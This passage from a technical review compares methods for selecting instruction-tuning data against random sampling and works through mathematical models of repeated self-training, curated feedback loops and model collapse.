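Lin and colleagues report that LEAD takes 10.3 hours to select data, against 98.0 for IFD. These figures are averages per round, though, and LEAD needs an IFD score for every example to form its difficulty bands, so they don't show that a complete run of LEAD takes a tenth as long as selecting once by IFD. None of the independent comparisons below includes LEAD, so the evidence for its gains still comes only from its inventors' own experiments.

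### Tests on small pools

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, trained LLaMA-7B, the model used for DiverseEvol, in more than 60 configurations. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools: Dolly (15,000 examples), Alpaca (52,000), FLAN (88,000) and Evol (196,000). They compared four methods with random samples drawn three times:

- AlpaGasus, which takes the examples that GPT-3.5 rates highest.
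- Longest, which takes the examples with the longest responses.
- Cherry, which is selection by IFD.
- DEITA, which scores examples with a trained model and skips any that are too similar to those already chosen.

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to open-ended requests, only DEITA beat random selection in every configuration, and its lead was smaller with 10,000 examples than with 5,000. The rankings of the other methods changed with the number of examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best of the four methods with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller size would have led someone to choose the worst method for the larger one.

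Results depended on the benchmark as much as on the budget. Random selection came last on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but its average score across seven tasks was competitive. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions, and IFEval does this by testing whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. Scores on the two barely correlated, and at the largest budget the correlation was close to negative.

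Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any of the methods had chosen and drew random samples from what was left. Models trained on these samples did worse than the other models in most tests. So the methods find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample seems to contain enough of them.

Random samples often beat the full pool too, so beating it is weak evidence that a selection method works. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports five-seed averages for random sets of 10,000 examples drawn from three pools of 52,000 to 100,000. The random sets beat the full pool in all three cases with one of the paper's two models, but lost in all three with the other.

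### Tests on pools of millions

Developers of real systems often choose hundreds of thousands of examples from millions. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection at that scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tülu 2, an open model. They also used a sample of 200,000 from that pool. They trained Llama 2 7B on the chosen data and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks.

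| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR-base) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
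| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD and both perplexity rules scored below random selection in every column, and all three did worse when choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million than from a pool of 200,000. A larger pool contains more good examples but also more strange ones, and rules that select for extreme scores will pick the strange ones.

IFD's average in the last column is a little misleading. It scored 17.0 on SQuAD, where balanced random selection scored 87.9. SQuAD asks for a short answer from a passage and compares the wording, so a model loses marks if it gives the right answer within a paragraph. On AlpacaEval, IFD scored 57.4 and balanced random selection scored 43.2. Without SQuAD, IFD averages 38.9, between plain random (38.3) and balanced random (40.8). Ivison and colleagues found that IFD chose an unusually large amount of data from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations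 with ChatGPT. This would explain both results.

RDS+ held up much better. Like DiverseEvol, it represents each example by an average of the model's hidden states, but it gives later tokens more weight, with token i out of n getting weight i / (1 + 2 + … + n). DiverseEvol uses these embeddings to find examples far from the training set, while RDS+ uses them to find examples close to a set of queries, which are sample questions from the task the model will face. It goes through the queries in turn, taking the most similar remaining example for each, until it has enough.

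RDS+ therefore differs from random selection in that it uses information about what the test looks like. So do LESS, which compares gradients, and the two embedding methods. The methods that used no queries all did worse than random selection. Ivison and colleagues developed RDS+ and tuned it in the same setting as the table's first column, so its win is not an independent result.

RDS+ was also tested with queries from outside the benchmarks. With questions from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 50.4, almost as much as with the benchmark queries. With real conversations from WildChat, it scored 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. In a repeat of the Arena-Hard experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a different data pool, RDS+ averaged 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. RDS+ is good at finding data for a known target, but its advantage over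 random selection is unreliable without one.

### DiverseEvol and K-center

Neither Diddee and Ippolito nor Ivison and colleagues tested DiverseEvol or K-center. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested DiverseEvol, along with IFD, LESS and three other methods in which a model scores its own data, on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and some 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Nearly all the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin, though a few had a slight edge with particular models. Considering the resources that selection requires, they concluded that random selection was the better choice for large pools, and they made no exception for DiverseEvol.

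In earlier tests on pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples, the methods did well on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, but they lost their advantage when the pool grew to a million. This fits DiverseEvol's results, which came from pools of at most 52,002 examples.

Tests of K-center come from the inventors of rival methods. *Diversify and Conquer* reports an average of 42.7 for K-center and 43.8 for random selection, with K-center behind on all six benchmarks. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, greedy K-center scored 1.2 points below random selection on Llama, 1.0 above on Mistral and 0.1 above on Qwen. The inventors had as much reason to want random selection to do badly as K-center, so their interest shouldn't have affected which of the two came out ahead.

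*Diversify and Conquer* selected data once, using embeddings from a separate model, so it tested DiverseEvol's distance rule without its repeated rounds of selection. The rule might do better with those rounds, but the evidence is limited. In Wu and colleagues' results, the rounds made a large difference on one benchmark and a small one on another.

### Evidence that diversity helps

Other ways of selecting varied data did better than k-center in the same experiment. *Diversify and Conquer* selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 196,000 and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Bukharin and Zhao's QDIT, which combines a similarity measure with quality scores from a language model, averaged 45.2. A very simple method, which sorted the pool into k-means clusters and drew at random from each in proportion to its size, also averaged 45.2. Favouring high-quality examples within each cluster raised the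 average to 46.2, and choosing in rounds raised it to 46.9, or 3.1 points above random.

The version with rounds starts with equal weights for all the clusters. After each round of training, the model writes its own responses to the prompts it has trained on. A reward model, a separate network that scores responses, then compares them with the responses in the dataset. A cluster's score, s_j, is the average amount by which the dataset's responses are better. Its weight in the next round is

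new w_j = old w_j × s_j / (sum of all clusters' scores)

The program therefore draws more from clusters where the model still has something to learn, and less from clusters full of poor responses.

Because the weights multiply, small differences grow quickly. If two clusters keep scoring 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 after one round, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. This removes bad clusters fast, but it could also leave very little weight on a cluster of rare, useful examples that happened to score low. Over many rounds, the training data could narrow even though the loop never trains on its own output. *Diversify and Conquer* ran only three rounds when comparing scoring methods, too few to show whether this happens.

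There are also some reasons to doubt the gains. A proportional draw of 10,000 from clusters should have nearly the same mix as a plain random draw, so 1.4 points is a surprisingly large benefit. The reported score uses whichever number of clusters worked best, which would inflate it. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on data that Llama 2 had helped to choose, choosing in rounds averaged 59.6, slightly below 59.9 for random selection. Choosing once, with clusters and quality scores, averaged 61.2. The model doing the choosing seems to matter, but because Llama 2 helped to choose the data, the Llama 3 result doesn't test a model choosing for itself.

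Newer work gives the argument for diversity stronger support. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets and found that random selection often matched or beat them. They then clustered each dataset and measured how far each method's selections departed from the dataset's cluster proportions. Larger departures went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Random selection always stayed closest to the original proportions.

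Another method divided the data into as many clusters as the number of examples needed, then took one example from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more mixed collection, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Most of the wins were by less than two points, and the worst loss was by 4.7 points, on a programming test with 5% of the data.

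### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "diversity". K-center spreads its choices as far apart as possible, which over-represents rare examples. Drawing from clusters can keep the pool's proportions while ensuring that every large region is represented. Pandia and colleagues' correlations suggest that the benefit comes from staying close to the pool's proportions, which a random sample does by default.

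Small random samples are less likely to include rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 0.1% of a pool, a random 700 examples will miss it entirely about half the time, while a random 10,000 will almost never miss it. Clever selection can therefore help more at DiverseEvol's sample sizes than at those in most of the later tests. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested methods that, like RDS+, use queries from the target task. Random selection often trailed these methods at 500 examples and often caught up by 10,000. However, the ranking of the methods changed when Nayak and colleagues switched to another pool.

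There is also more to gain from selection when a few sources dominate the pool. Two collections, FLAN and Open Orca, supply 94% of Ivison and colleagues' 5.8 million examples. Drawing evenly from all the sources, with no model involved in the choice, added three points at 326,000 examples. When they used a different pool and Llama 3.1, balancing made almost no difference (74.7 against 74.6). Anyone testing a diversity rule on a mixed pool should compare it with a balanced draw as well as a plain random one, because otherwise the rule gets credit for gains that balancing the sources could have produced.

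The choice of test also affects the result. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that IFD beats DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but loses to it on BBH. *H-MSAE* (2026), which picks 50,000 examples from 939,000 to cover as many concepts as possible, reports beating random selection at all three model sizes tested, with clearer gains over rival methods on subjective tests than on objective ones. All of DiverseEvol's published wins are on open-ended questions marked by GPT-4. IFD also did well on this kind of test before it failed on SQuAD. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single selection rule changed with the task and the size of the model, so developers have little basis for choosing one in advance.

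### The cost of selection

A random sample costs practically nothing to draw. Diddee and Ippolito calculated the cost of the other methods on rented GPUs. For Dolly, IFD cost $32.07 and DEITA $9.98, while training on all 15,000 examples cost $5.20. For Evol, the largest pool, DEITA was cheaper than full training ($130 versus $216), but IFD cost $427.

Slow software probably accounts for much of IFD's running time. Scoring an example means running the model on it about twice, while training on it three times takes about as much computation as nine runs. IFD should therefore need less than a quarter of the computation of full training. In Diddee and Ippolito's timings, scoring 1,000 examples for DEITA took 120 minutes with ordinary code and two minutes with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly.

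Ivison and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead, which avoids this problem. By their formulas, choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million with RDS+ takes about 190 times as much computation as training on them. Choosing 326,000 takes about six times as much as training, and choosing 2.5 million takes less than training. They found that RDS+ used computation better than random selection only from about 326,000 examples upward. At that size, it scored 50.9 with roughly 40% of the computation needed to train on the entire pool, which scored 50.8. A smaller model can also choose the data. Across eight trained models, scores averaged 61.9 with data chosen by a model with 1.5 billion weights, compared with 63.0 with data chosen by Llama 2 7B.

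RDS+ runs the model over the pool once and can use the embeddings again for another task, whereas DiverseEvol needs new ones every round.

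## Mathematical results on repeated self-training

No model in these comparisons trained on its own output. To study that case, researchers have replaced the language model with something simple enough to analyze mathematically, such as a bell curve or a linear regression. Their calculations show several ways a self-training loop can drift and how fast each kind of drift happens.

### Losing variety through sampling

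The simplest case is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The model consists of two numbers, an estimated mean and variance. In each round, a program draws n samples from the current model, discards all earlier data, and fits a new model by maximum likelihood. This method chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable, which are the samples' average, x̄, and their average squared distance from x̄.

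The new variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ is always at least as close to the samples as μ is. The size of the shortfall comes from an identity:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages nσ². The second averages σ², because the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. The difference is (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². The next round starts from this smaller variance and loses another 1/n of it, so after t rounds

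expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With ten samples per round, losing that much takes only ten rounds. The lost variance becomes error in the mean. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the model's mean is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from μ.

Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but the variance still goes to zero. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof, which it credits to Shumailov and colleagues. With the correction, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a round that raises the variance by half and another that cuts it by half leave only 75% of it. With 100 samples per round, a typical run keeps only about 36% of the variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs in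 which the variance grew keep the average at 100%. The uncorrected figure of 37% is also an average raised by a few runs, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Sampling error alone probably does little harm in loops of realistic size. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per round, and a Gaussian refitted to that many samples each round would lose about 0.1% of its variance in ten rounds. A language model might lose variety faster, since it has billions of parameters to estimate instead of two.

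The Gaussian also can't show how rare kinds of example disappear for good, because a bell curve can still produce an unusual value however narrow it gets. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of the data. A sample of 100 misses it entirely 37% of the time, and a model that matches its sample exactly will never produce it again. Within ten rounds it disappears more than 80% of the time, while a Gaussian trained on samples of the same size loses only a tenth of its variance. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) likewise reports that exact counts over a limited number of rounds capture losses in the tail that Gaussian approximations miss.

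### How much real data is enough

A closed loop gets no fresh data, but a developer who collects text from the web gets a mixture of human and model-written text, often without knowing which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out when such a mixture is enough to avoid model collapse. Their loop begins with a Gaussian fitted to real samples. Each round adds a batch to all the earlier data and refits the Gaussian to the whole pool. A sample in batch t comes from the current model with probability αₜ and from the real distribution otherwise, and the fit treats both alike.

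They proved that the estimates converge to the true mean and variance if, and only if, this sum is infinite:

Σ (1 − αₜ) · (size of batch t) / (size of the pool with batch t added)

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is new real data. If all batches are the same size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool, so the terms are about (1 − αₜ)/t. The table shows what this means for four ways of supplying real data.

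| Real share of batch t | At round 100 | At round 1,000,000 | Converges to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| 1/t | 1% | 0.0001% | No |
| 1/√t | 10% | 0.1% | No |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 7% | Yes |

The real share can therefore fall towards zero, but only extremely slowly.

Failing this test is less serious than "collapse" suggests. If the loop starts with 100 real samples and never gets another, the expected variance falls by at most 2%, because the loop keeps its old data. However, the estimates never get closer to the truth than those 100 samples allow.

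Passing it may not help much in practice either. If the model's share of each batch, α, is below half, the mean's squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the pool, as it would with purely real data. Above half, it falls in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when α is 0.9, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when α is 0.99. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's examples, with α at 0.9, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. They also calculated that, with a million samples in the pool and α between 0.9 and 0.95, if the real samples can be identified, their mean alone is as accurate as the mixed pool's would be with about a thousand times as many effective samples.

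Turgeman and Tirer then trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and measured its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. With any fixed share of real images in the training data, the FID stayed better than its starting value. Without real images, it never improved, though it didn't get worse without limit. When generated images dominated the mixture, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which the theorem doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

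Other assumptions lead to a stricter requirement. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) measures distance between distributions differently and proves that training stays within a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. Neither result covers a loop that selects among the model's outputs, as nearly all schemes for language models do.

### Small preferences compound

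Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added selection to the loop. Their generator produces K candidates, and a person picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the chance of picking candidate k is

exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

A candidate with a higher reward is more likely to win but doesn't always do so. The next generator reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly. When K is very large, the total in the denominator hardly varies from one set of candidates to the next, and the update becomes

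pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under pₜ)

Each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x))

where ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and people prefer the first with a weight of 1.2 to 1. Few people would notice this preference after one round, when the first style has risen only from 50% to 54.5%. But the odds are 1.2ᵗ to 1 after t rounds, so the first style reaches 86% after ten rounds and 99.6% after 30. With only two candidates per choice, the change is slower because many pairs contain the same style twice. The first style then reaches 71% after ten rounds and 94% after 30.

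The formula also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of tuning language models to people's preferences. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original. The best solution is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Ten rounds of choosing and retraining therefore give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/10, and 30 rounds the same as β = 1/30. Developers choose β in RLHF, whereas this loop weakens the equivalent penalty every round without anyone deciding that it should.

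R-Zero's KL penalty weakens in the same way. If the reward stays fixed and training finds the best solution every time, a penalty of β against the previous model in each of t rounds has the same effect as a single penalty of β/t against the starting model.

The preference can come from accuracy rather than taste. In a loop like STaR, if one method reaches the right answer 90% of the time and another 75%, the filter keeps the first method's solutions at 1.2 times the rate of the second's. If the model learned its training set perfectly, this would happen only once, because every later solution would be correct and the filter would remove nothing. Real models still make mistakes, so the second method's share can keep shrinking.

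Ferbach and colleagues also proved a result about variance. If r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach, then

average of exp(r) in round t+1 ≥ average in round t + [(K − 1)/K] · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*)

The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the variance of the reward across the current model's outputs. A generator whose outputs vary widely in quality improves quickly, but improving makes the outputs more alike, so later rounds gain less. Eventually, the average reward reaches its maximum and the variance reaches zero. In the two-style example, with many candidates, the first round's gain is about 65 times the gain after 30 rounds.

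Outputs can still vary when the variance in their reward is zero. The limit is the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, so if several styles share that reward, they all remain in their original proportions. The loop removes more variety when the reward distinguishes more finely between outputs, because fewer of them tie. For example, a score out of 100 produces fewer ties than a pass or fail.

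Ferbach and colleagues tested this on images, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 through simulated choices, and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward doesn't name a class, but the class proportions still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

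The theory assumes that the reward never changes and that each generator can match its training data perfectly. It also can't describe a model learning anything new, because an output with zero probability at the start stays at zero, however high its reward. A real network generalises from its training examples, so it might learn something new, or it might extend a preference to outputs that nobody compared.

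### Mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues proved that adding fixed data each round, either real examples or samples from the first model, can keep the KL divergence from the reference distribution below a fixed limit. With K candidates per choice, the guarantee holds only if the reference data make up more than (K − 1)/K of each training set, or more than three quarters when K is 4. In their CIFAR-10 test, class proportions stayed roughly even when two thirds of the training images were real, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

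Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, found where the loop settles when K is very large. If α is now the share of reference data, the long-run probability of output x is

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · α / [1 − (1 − α) · Q(x)/c]

Q(x) is the average of exp(reward) over the people choosing, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the two styles with a preference of 1.2 to 1, this gives:

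| Reference data in each training set | Long-run share of the favoured style |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 54% |

Even 1% reference data prevents total collapse, but keeping the two styles near their original balance takes much more. Reference data also limit how much the loop can improve, since they hold back good changes as well as bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that a loop without reference data is unstable. If people like two styles equally, both survive, but if they prefer one by 1.001 to 1, the other eventually disappears. The favoured style would take more than 4,000 rounds to reach 99%, so this instability matters more for the theory than for a loop of ten rounds. If half the training data were reference data, the same preference would move the final balance by only about 0.03 percentage points.

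### Alternating conflicting preferences

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proposed keeping variety without any reference data, by having people with conflicting preferences take turns. For each choice, the program uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [q · exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x))/Z₂]

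where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) under the current model.

To see why this can work, suppose each group strongly prefers its own style and picks it whenever it appears among the candidates. With enough candidates, both styles nearly always appear. The first group's style then makes up a share q of the next training set, however rare it is in the current model, whereas under a single preference nothing brings back a style that is becoming rarer.

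Weak preferences offer much less protection, because each group often picks the other's style. If each group prefers its own style by a factor of w, both styles survive under the update formula only if q lies between 1/(1 + w) and w/(1 + w). That range is about 9% to 91% for preferences of 10 to 1, but only 45.5% to 54.5% for preferences of 1.2 to 1. Even within the narrower range, small imbalances have large effects. If the first group makes 52% of the choices, its style eventually reaches 72%, though this takes hundreds of rounds. Falahati and colleagues' own guarantee, which covers more general cases, applies only when preferences are stronger than 2 to 1, even if the groups make equal numbers of choices.

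They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of preferences, each for one class of image, and reported the entropy of the classes that the generator produced. Converted to an effective number of classes, as in the Vendi Score, this was about 1.0 out of ten for a single preference, 3.0 for two balanced preferences and 5.4 for five. With a 40:60 split between two preferences, it was 2.2, and with a 30:70 split it was only 1.0, no better than with a single preference. Alternating preferences therefore preserved some variety, but much of what no group preferred still disappeared.

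The theory has the same limitation. Falahati and colleagues assume that outputs outside the two groups' favourites lose probability every round. This assumption rules out a compromise that both groups like well enough to keep choosing. When they moved the two favourites close together in a simulation, the model collapsed onto a compromise between them.

When the preferences are strong, the final shares match a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share of the choices. Falahati and colleagues call this a fair compromise, but it is only as fair as the split of choices between the groups. A group that makes 10% of the choices gets about 10% of the outputs, even if it should have had more or less influence.

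Ordinary disagreement between people doesn't have this protective effect. In Zhao and colleagues' model, that disagreement is independent noise on each candidate. The noise averages out into the single score Q(x), and without reference data the loop collapses onto whatever has the highest Q. To preserve variety, one person or scoring rule has to apply a consistent preference to a whole set of candidates, and another has to apply a different preference to the next set. A developer who averages everyone's marks into one reward before choosing would lose the benefit.

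### Removing noise, then signal

In the results so far, each round started from an accurate model and could only move away from it or sharpen a preference. Many loops start from a model trained on noisy data, and a few rounds can reduce its error. The linear-regression result in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, by Wu and colleagues, includes both effects.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The first model learns its weights from n examples with noisy labels. Each later round draws n fresh inputs, labels them with the latest model's predictions, and fits a new model to those labels. Because the number of features, p, is larger than n, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Each model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

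This choice makes the new model lose part of what the old one learned, because the n inputs determine the old model's weights along only n of the p directions. The new model matches the old one in those directions and has zero weight in the rest. Since the next round's inputs cover different directions, each round erases more. Noise is spread over all directions, so when there are twice as many features as examples, about half of the remaining noise is lost each round. The signal lasts longer if it lies in a direction along which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any set of inputs will determine the weight in that direction well.

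In the simplest version of the result, the signal lies in a single direction. Let s be the variance of the inputs in that direction, compared with 1 in every other. Let τ = p/n − 1, let r² be the squared size of the true weights, and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the original labels. As p and n grow, the error in round t approaches Bₜ + Vₜ, where

Bₜ = r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr² · s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

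V₀ = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)²

Bₜ is the error from lost signal, and it grows each round. Vₜ is the random error, made up of the remaining original noise plus a small new error from each round's random choice of inputs. The table gives the values for s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Round | Lost signal (B) | Random error (V) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
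| 0 (original labels) | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 13 | 4.46 | 0.03 | 4.49 |

The first three rounds remove nearly three quarters of the error without any new labels. After that, so little random error remains that reducing it further no longer makes up for the lost signal. By round 13, the model is worse than it was before self-training. If the loop ran forever, the error would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

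How long self-training helps depends on how noisy the original data is. If σ² is 0.1 instead of 4, the first round raises the error from 0.17 to 0.24. This suggests that self-training can help more when it starts from rough data than from carefully checked data, and that the best number of rounds may differ between projects.

Stopping at the round with the lowest total error can also harm weaker features. Wu and colleagues extended the result to signals in several directions, each fading at its own rate. By round 3 in the example, a feature with s = 25 still has 85% of its original weight, but one with s = 2 has only 20%. The weak feature contributes little to the total error, so the total can be at its lowest when that feature has already lost most of its weight. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines a related danger, in which a program uses labels passed down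 through several models to decide which variables to keep, and may discard ones that matter before the final fit.

Wu and colleagues also show how to find the best stopping round without clean test data. Their method estimates the error from the original noisy examples, correcting for how closely the first model fitted them, and they prove that the estimate becomes accurate as the data grow. The method requires knowing exactly which directions each round kept, which is easy to calculate for a linear model but has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

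They found a similar U-shaped curve when they trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of label noise. With more noise, the error kept falling for longer, as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to linear models, though classifying images is very different from writing text.

The result depends on having fewer examples than features. With more examples, each new model would be identical to the previous one. The theory also assumes fresh inputs every round and no filtering of the labels. STaR and R-Zero both filter, and Wu and colleagues name filtered pseudo-labels as a case the theory still needs to cover.

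### Filters that speed up collapse

Filtering is meant to prevent drift by removing bad examples before they reach the next model. Qiao and colleagues studied what happens when the filter checks new examples against a narrow sample of real data. They had in mind hospitals and banks, which often can't share their records. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might check synthetic records against its own and reject realistic records of children as errors.

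Their mathematical version again uses a Gaussian. Each round generates samples, keeps a fixed share, those closest to a target u*, adds them to all the earlier data, and refits the Gaussian to the whole pool. Without the filter, at 100 samples per round, the expected variance would settle at about 98% of its original value. With the filter, they proved that the mean converges to u* and the variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool.

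They also proved how fast this happens. The total variance after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−ψ). In one dimension,

ψ = 1 − (average squared value of the kept samples)

with the samples measured in standard deviations from the current mean. (In several dimensions, ψ comes from the direction that the filter narrows least.) A stricter filter keeps samples closer to the target, which makes ψ larger and the loss faster.

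The next table shows this calculation for a target at the exact centre of the true distribution, assuming that each round adds as many examples as the first set contained and that there are enough examples to ignore sampling error.

| Share of samples kept | ψ | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.38 | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 9% | 1% |

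Even a filter that discards the most unusual tenth of examples removes more than half the variance in ten rounds. Sampling 8,000 examples per round without a filter would remove about 0.1% in ten rounds. In a loop of that size, which examples the filter keeps affects the variance far more than the number of examples does.

The variance in the table collapses even though the target is exactly right, so the theorem's result doesn't depend on a biased reference, despite the paper's title. Any filter that keeps the examples closest to one ideal point will lose variety, and a biased reference adds a second problem by putting that point in the wrong place. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of filter, such as a program that runs code and keeps every correct solution rather than those closest to one ideal, or DiverseEvol's distance rule, which favours examples far from those it already has.

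Qiao and colleagues studied bias more directly. They divided real images among ten parties so that each had a skewed sample, then trained an image generator for ten rounds. In each round, they generated four times as many images as they kept. The table compares three standard filters with random selection on CIFAR-10. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator reproduces, so higher is better.

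| Selection method | FID (lower is better) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to each cluster's centre | 102 | 0.40 |
| Closest to the reference images' centre | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the reference images' covariance | 115 | 0.47 |
| Combined references, first method | 71 | 0.58 |
| Combined references, second method | 85 | 0.57 |

All three standard filters had lower recall than random selection, and two also had a worse FID. The cluster method improved the FID slightly but reduced variety, so a developer who checked only the FID would have thought it was working. When each party's reference was a representative sample, the filters helped, which supports the view that the skewed references caused the poor results.

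The last two rows show results for Qiao and colleagues' remedy. The parties jointly build a stand-in for their combined data without exchanging the original images, and the filter uses that instead of one party's sample. This method did much better here, but it relies on the parties' data together covering the whole distribution. If every hospital treated mostly elderly patients, combining their references would still leave out children.

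The harm also depended on the type of image. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, all three standard filters gave a better FID and higher recall than random selection, even with skewed references. Qiao and colleagues think this is because faces are so alike in structure that even a biased sample shows what a face should look like.

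## Long runs of self-training, round by round

Language models in self-training loops tend to improve for a while and then get worse, following the U-shaped error curve of the linear-regression model. In most experiments that tested the model after every round, the best score came between the second and ninth rounds. The clearest exception kept improving for 200 rounds, but it used an exact proof checker and had a fixed list of outside problems as targets.

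The early papers established that a model can improve by training on its own filtered answers, but their experiments ended too soon to show how long the improvement lasts. Zelikman and colleagues repeated STaR until its scores levelled off, and Yuan and colleagues trained their Self-Rewarding model for three rounds. Like STaR, ReST-EM (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a model on those of its answers that pass a correctness check, and it repeats this cycle a few times.

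### The generation-verification gap

A loop like Self-Rewarding, in which the model marks its own answers, can only help if the answers it marks highly are better than its answers in general. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. When model g marks the answers of model f,

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers)

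where J is the average score, which for mathematics is accuracy. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. It accepts all 50 right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 20. Of the 80 answers it keeps, 50 are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 62.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. If the next model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, it will be right 62.5% of the time and will accept all of its mistakes. Filtering will then no longer improve accuracy, so the gap will be zero even though 37.5% of the answers are wrong.

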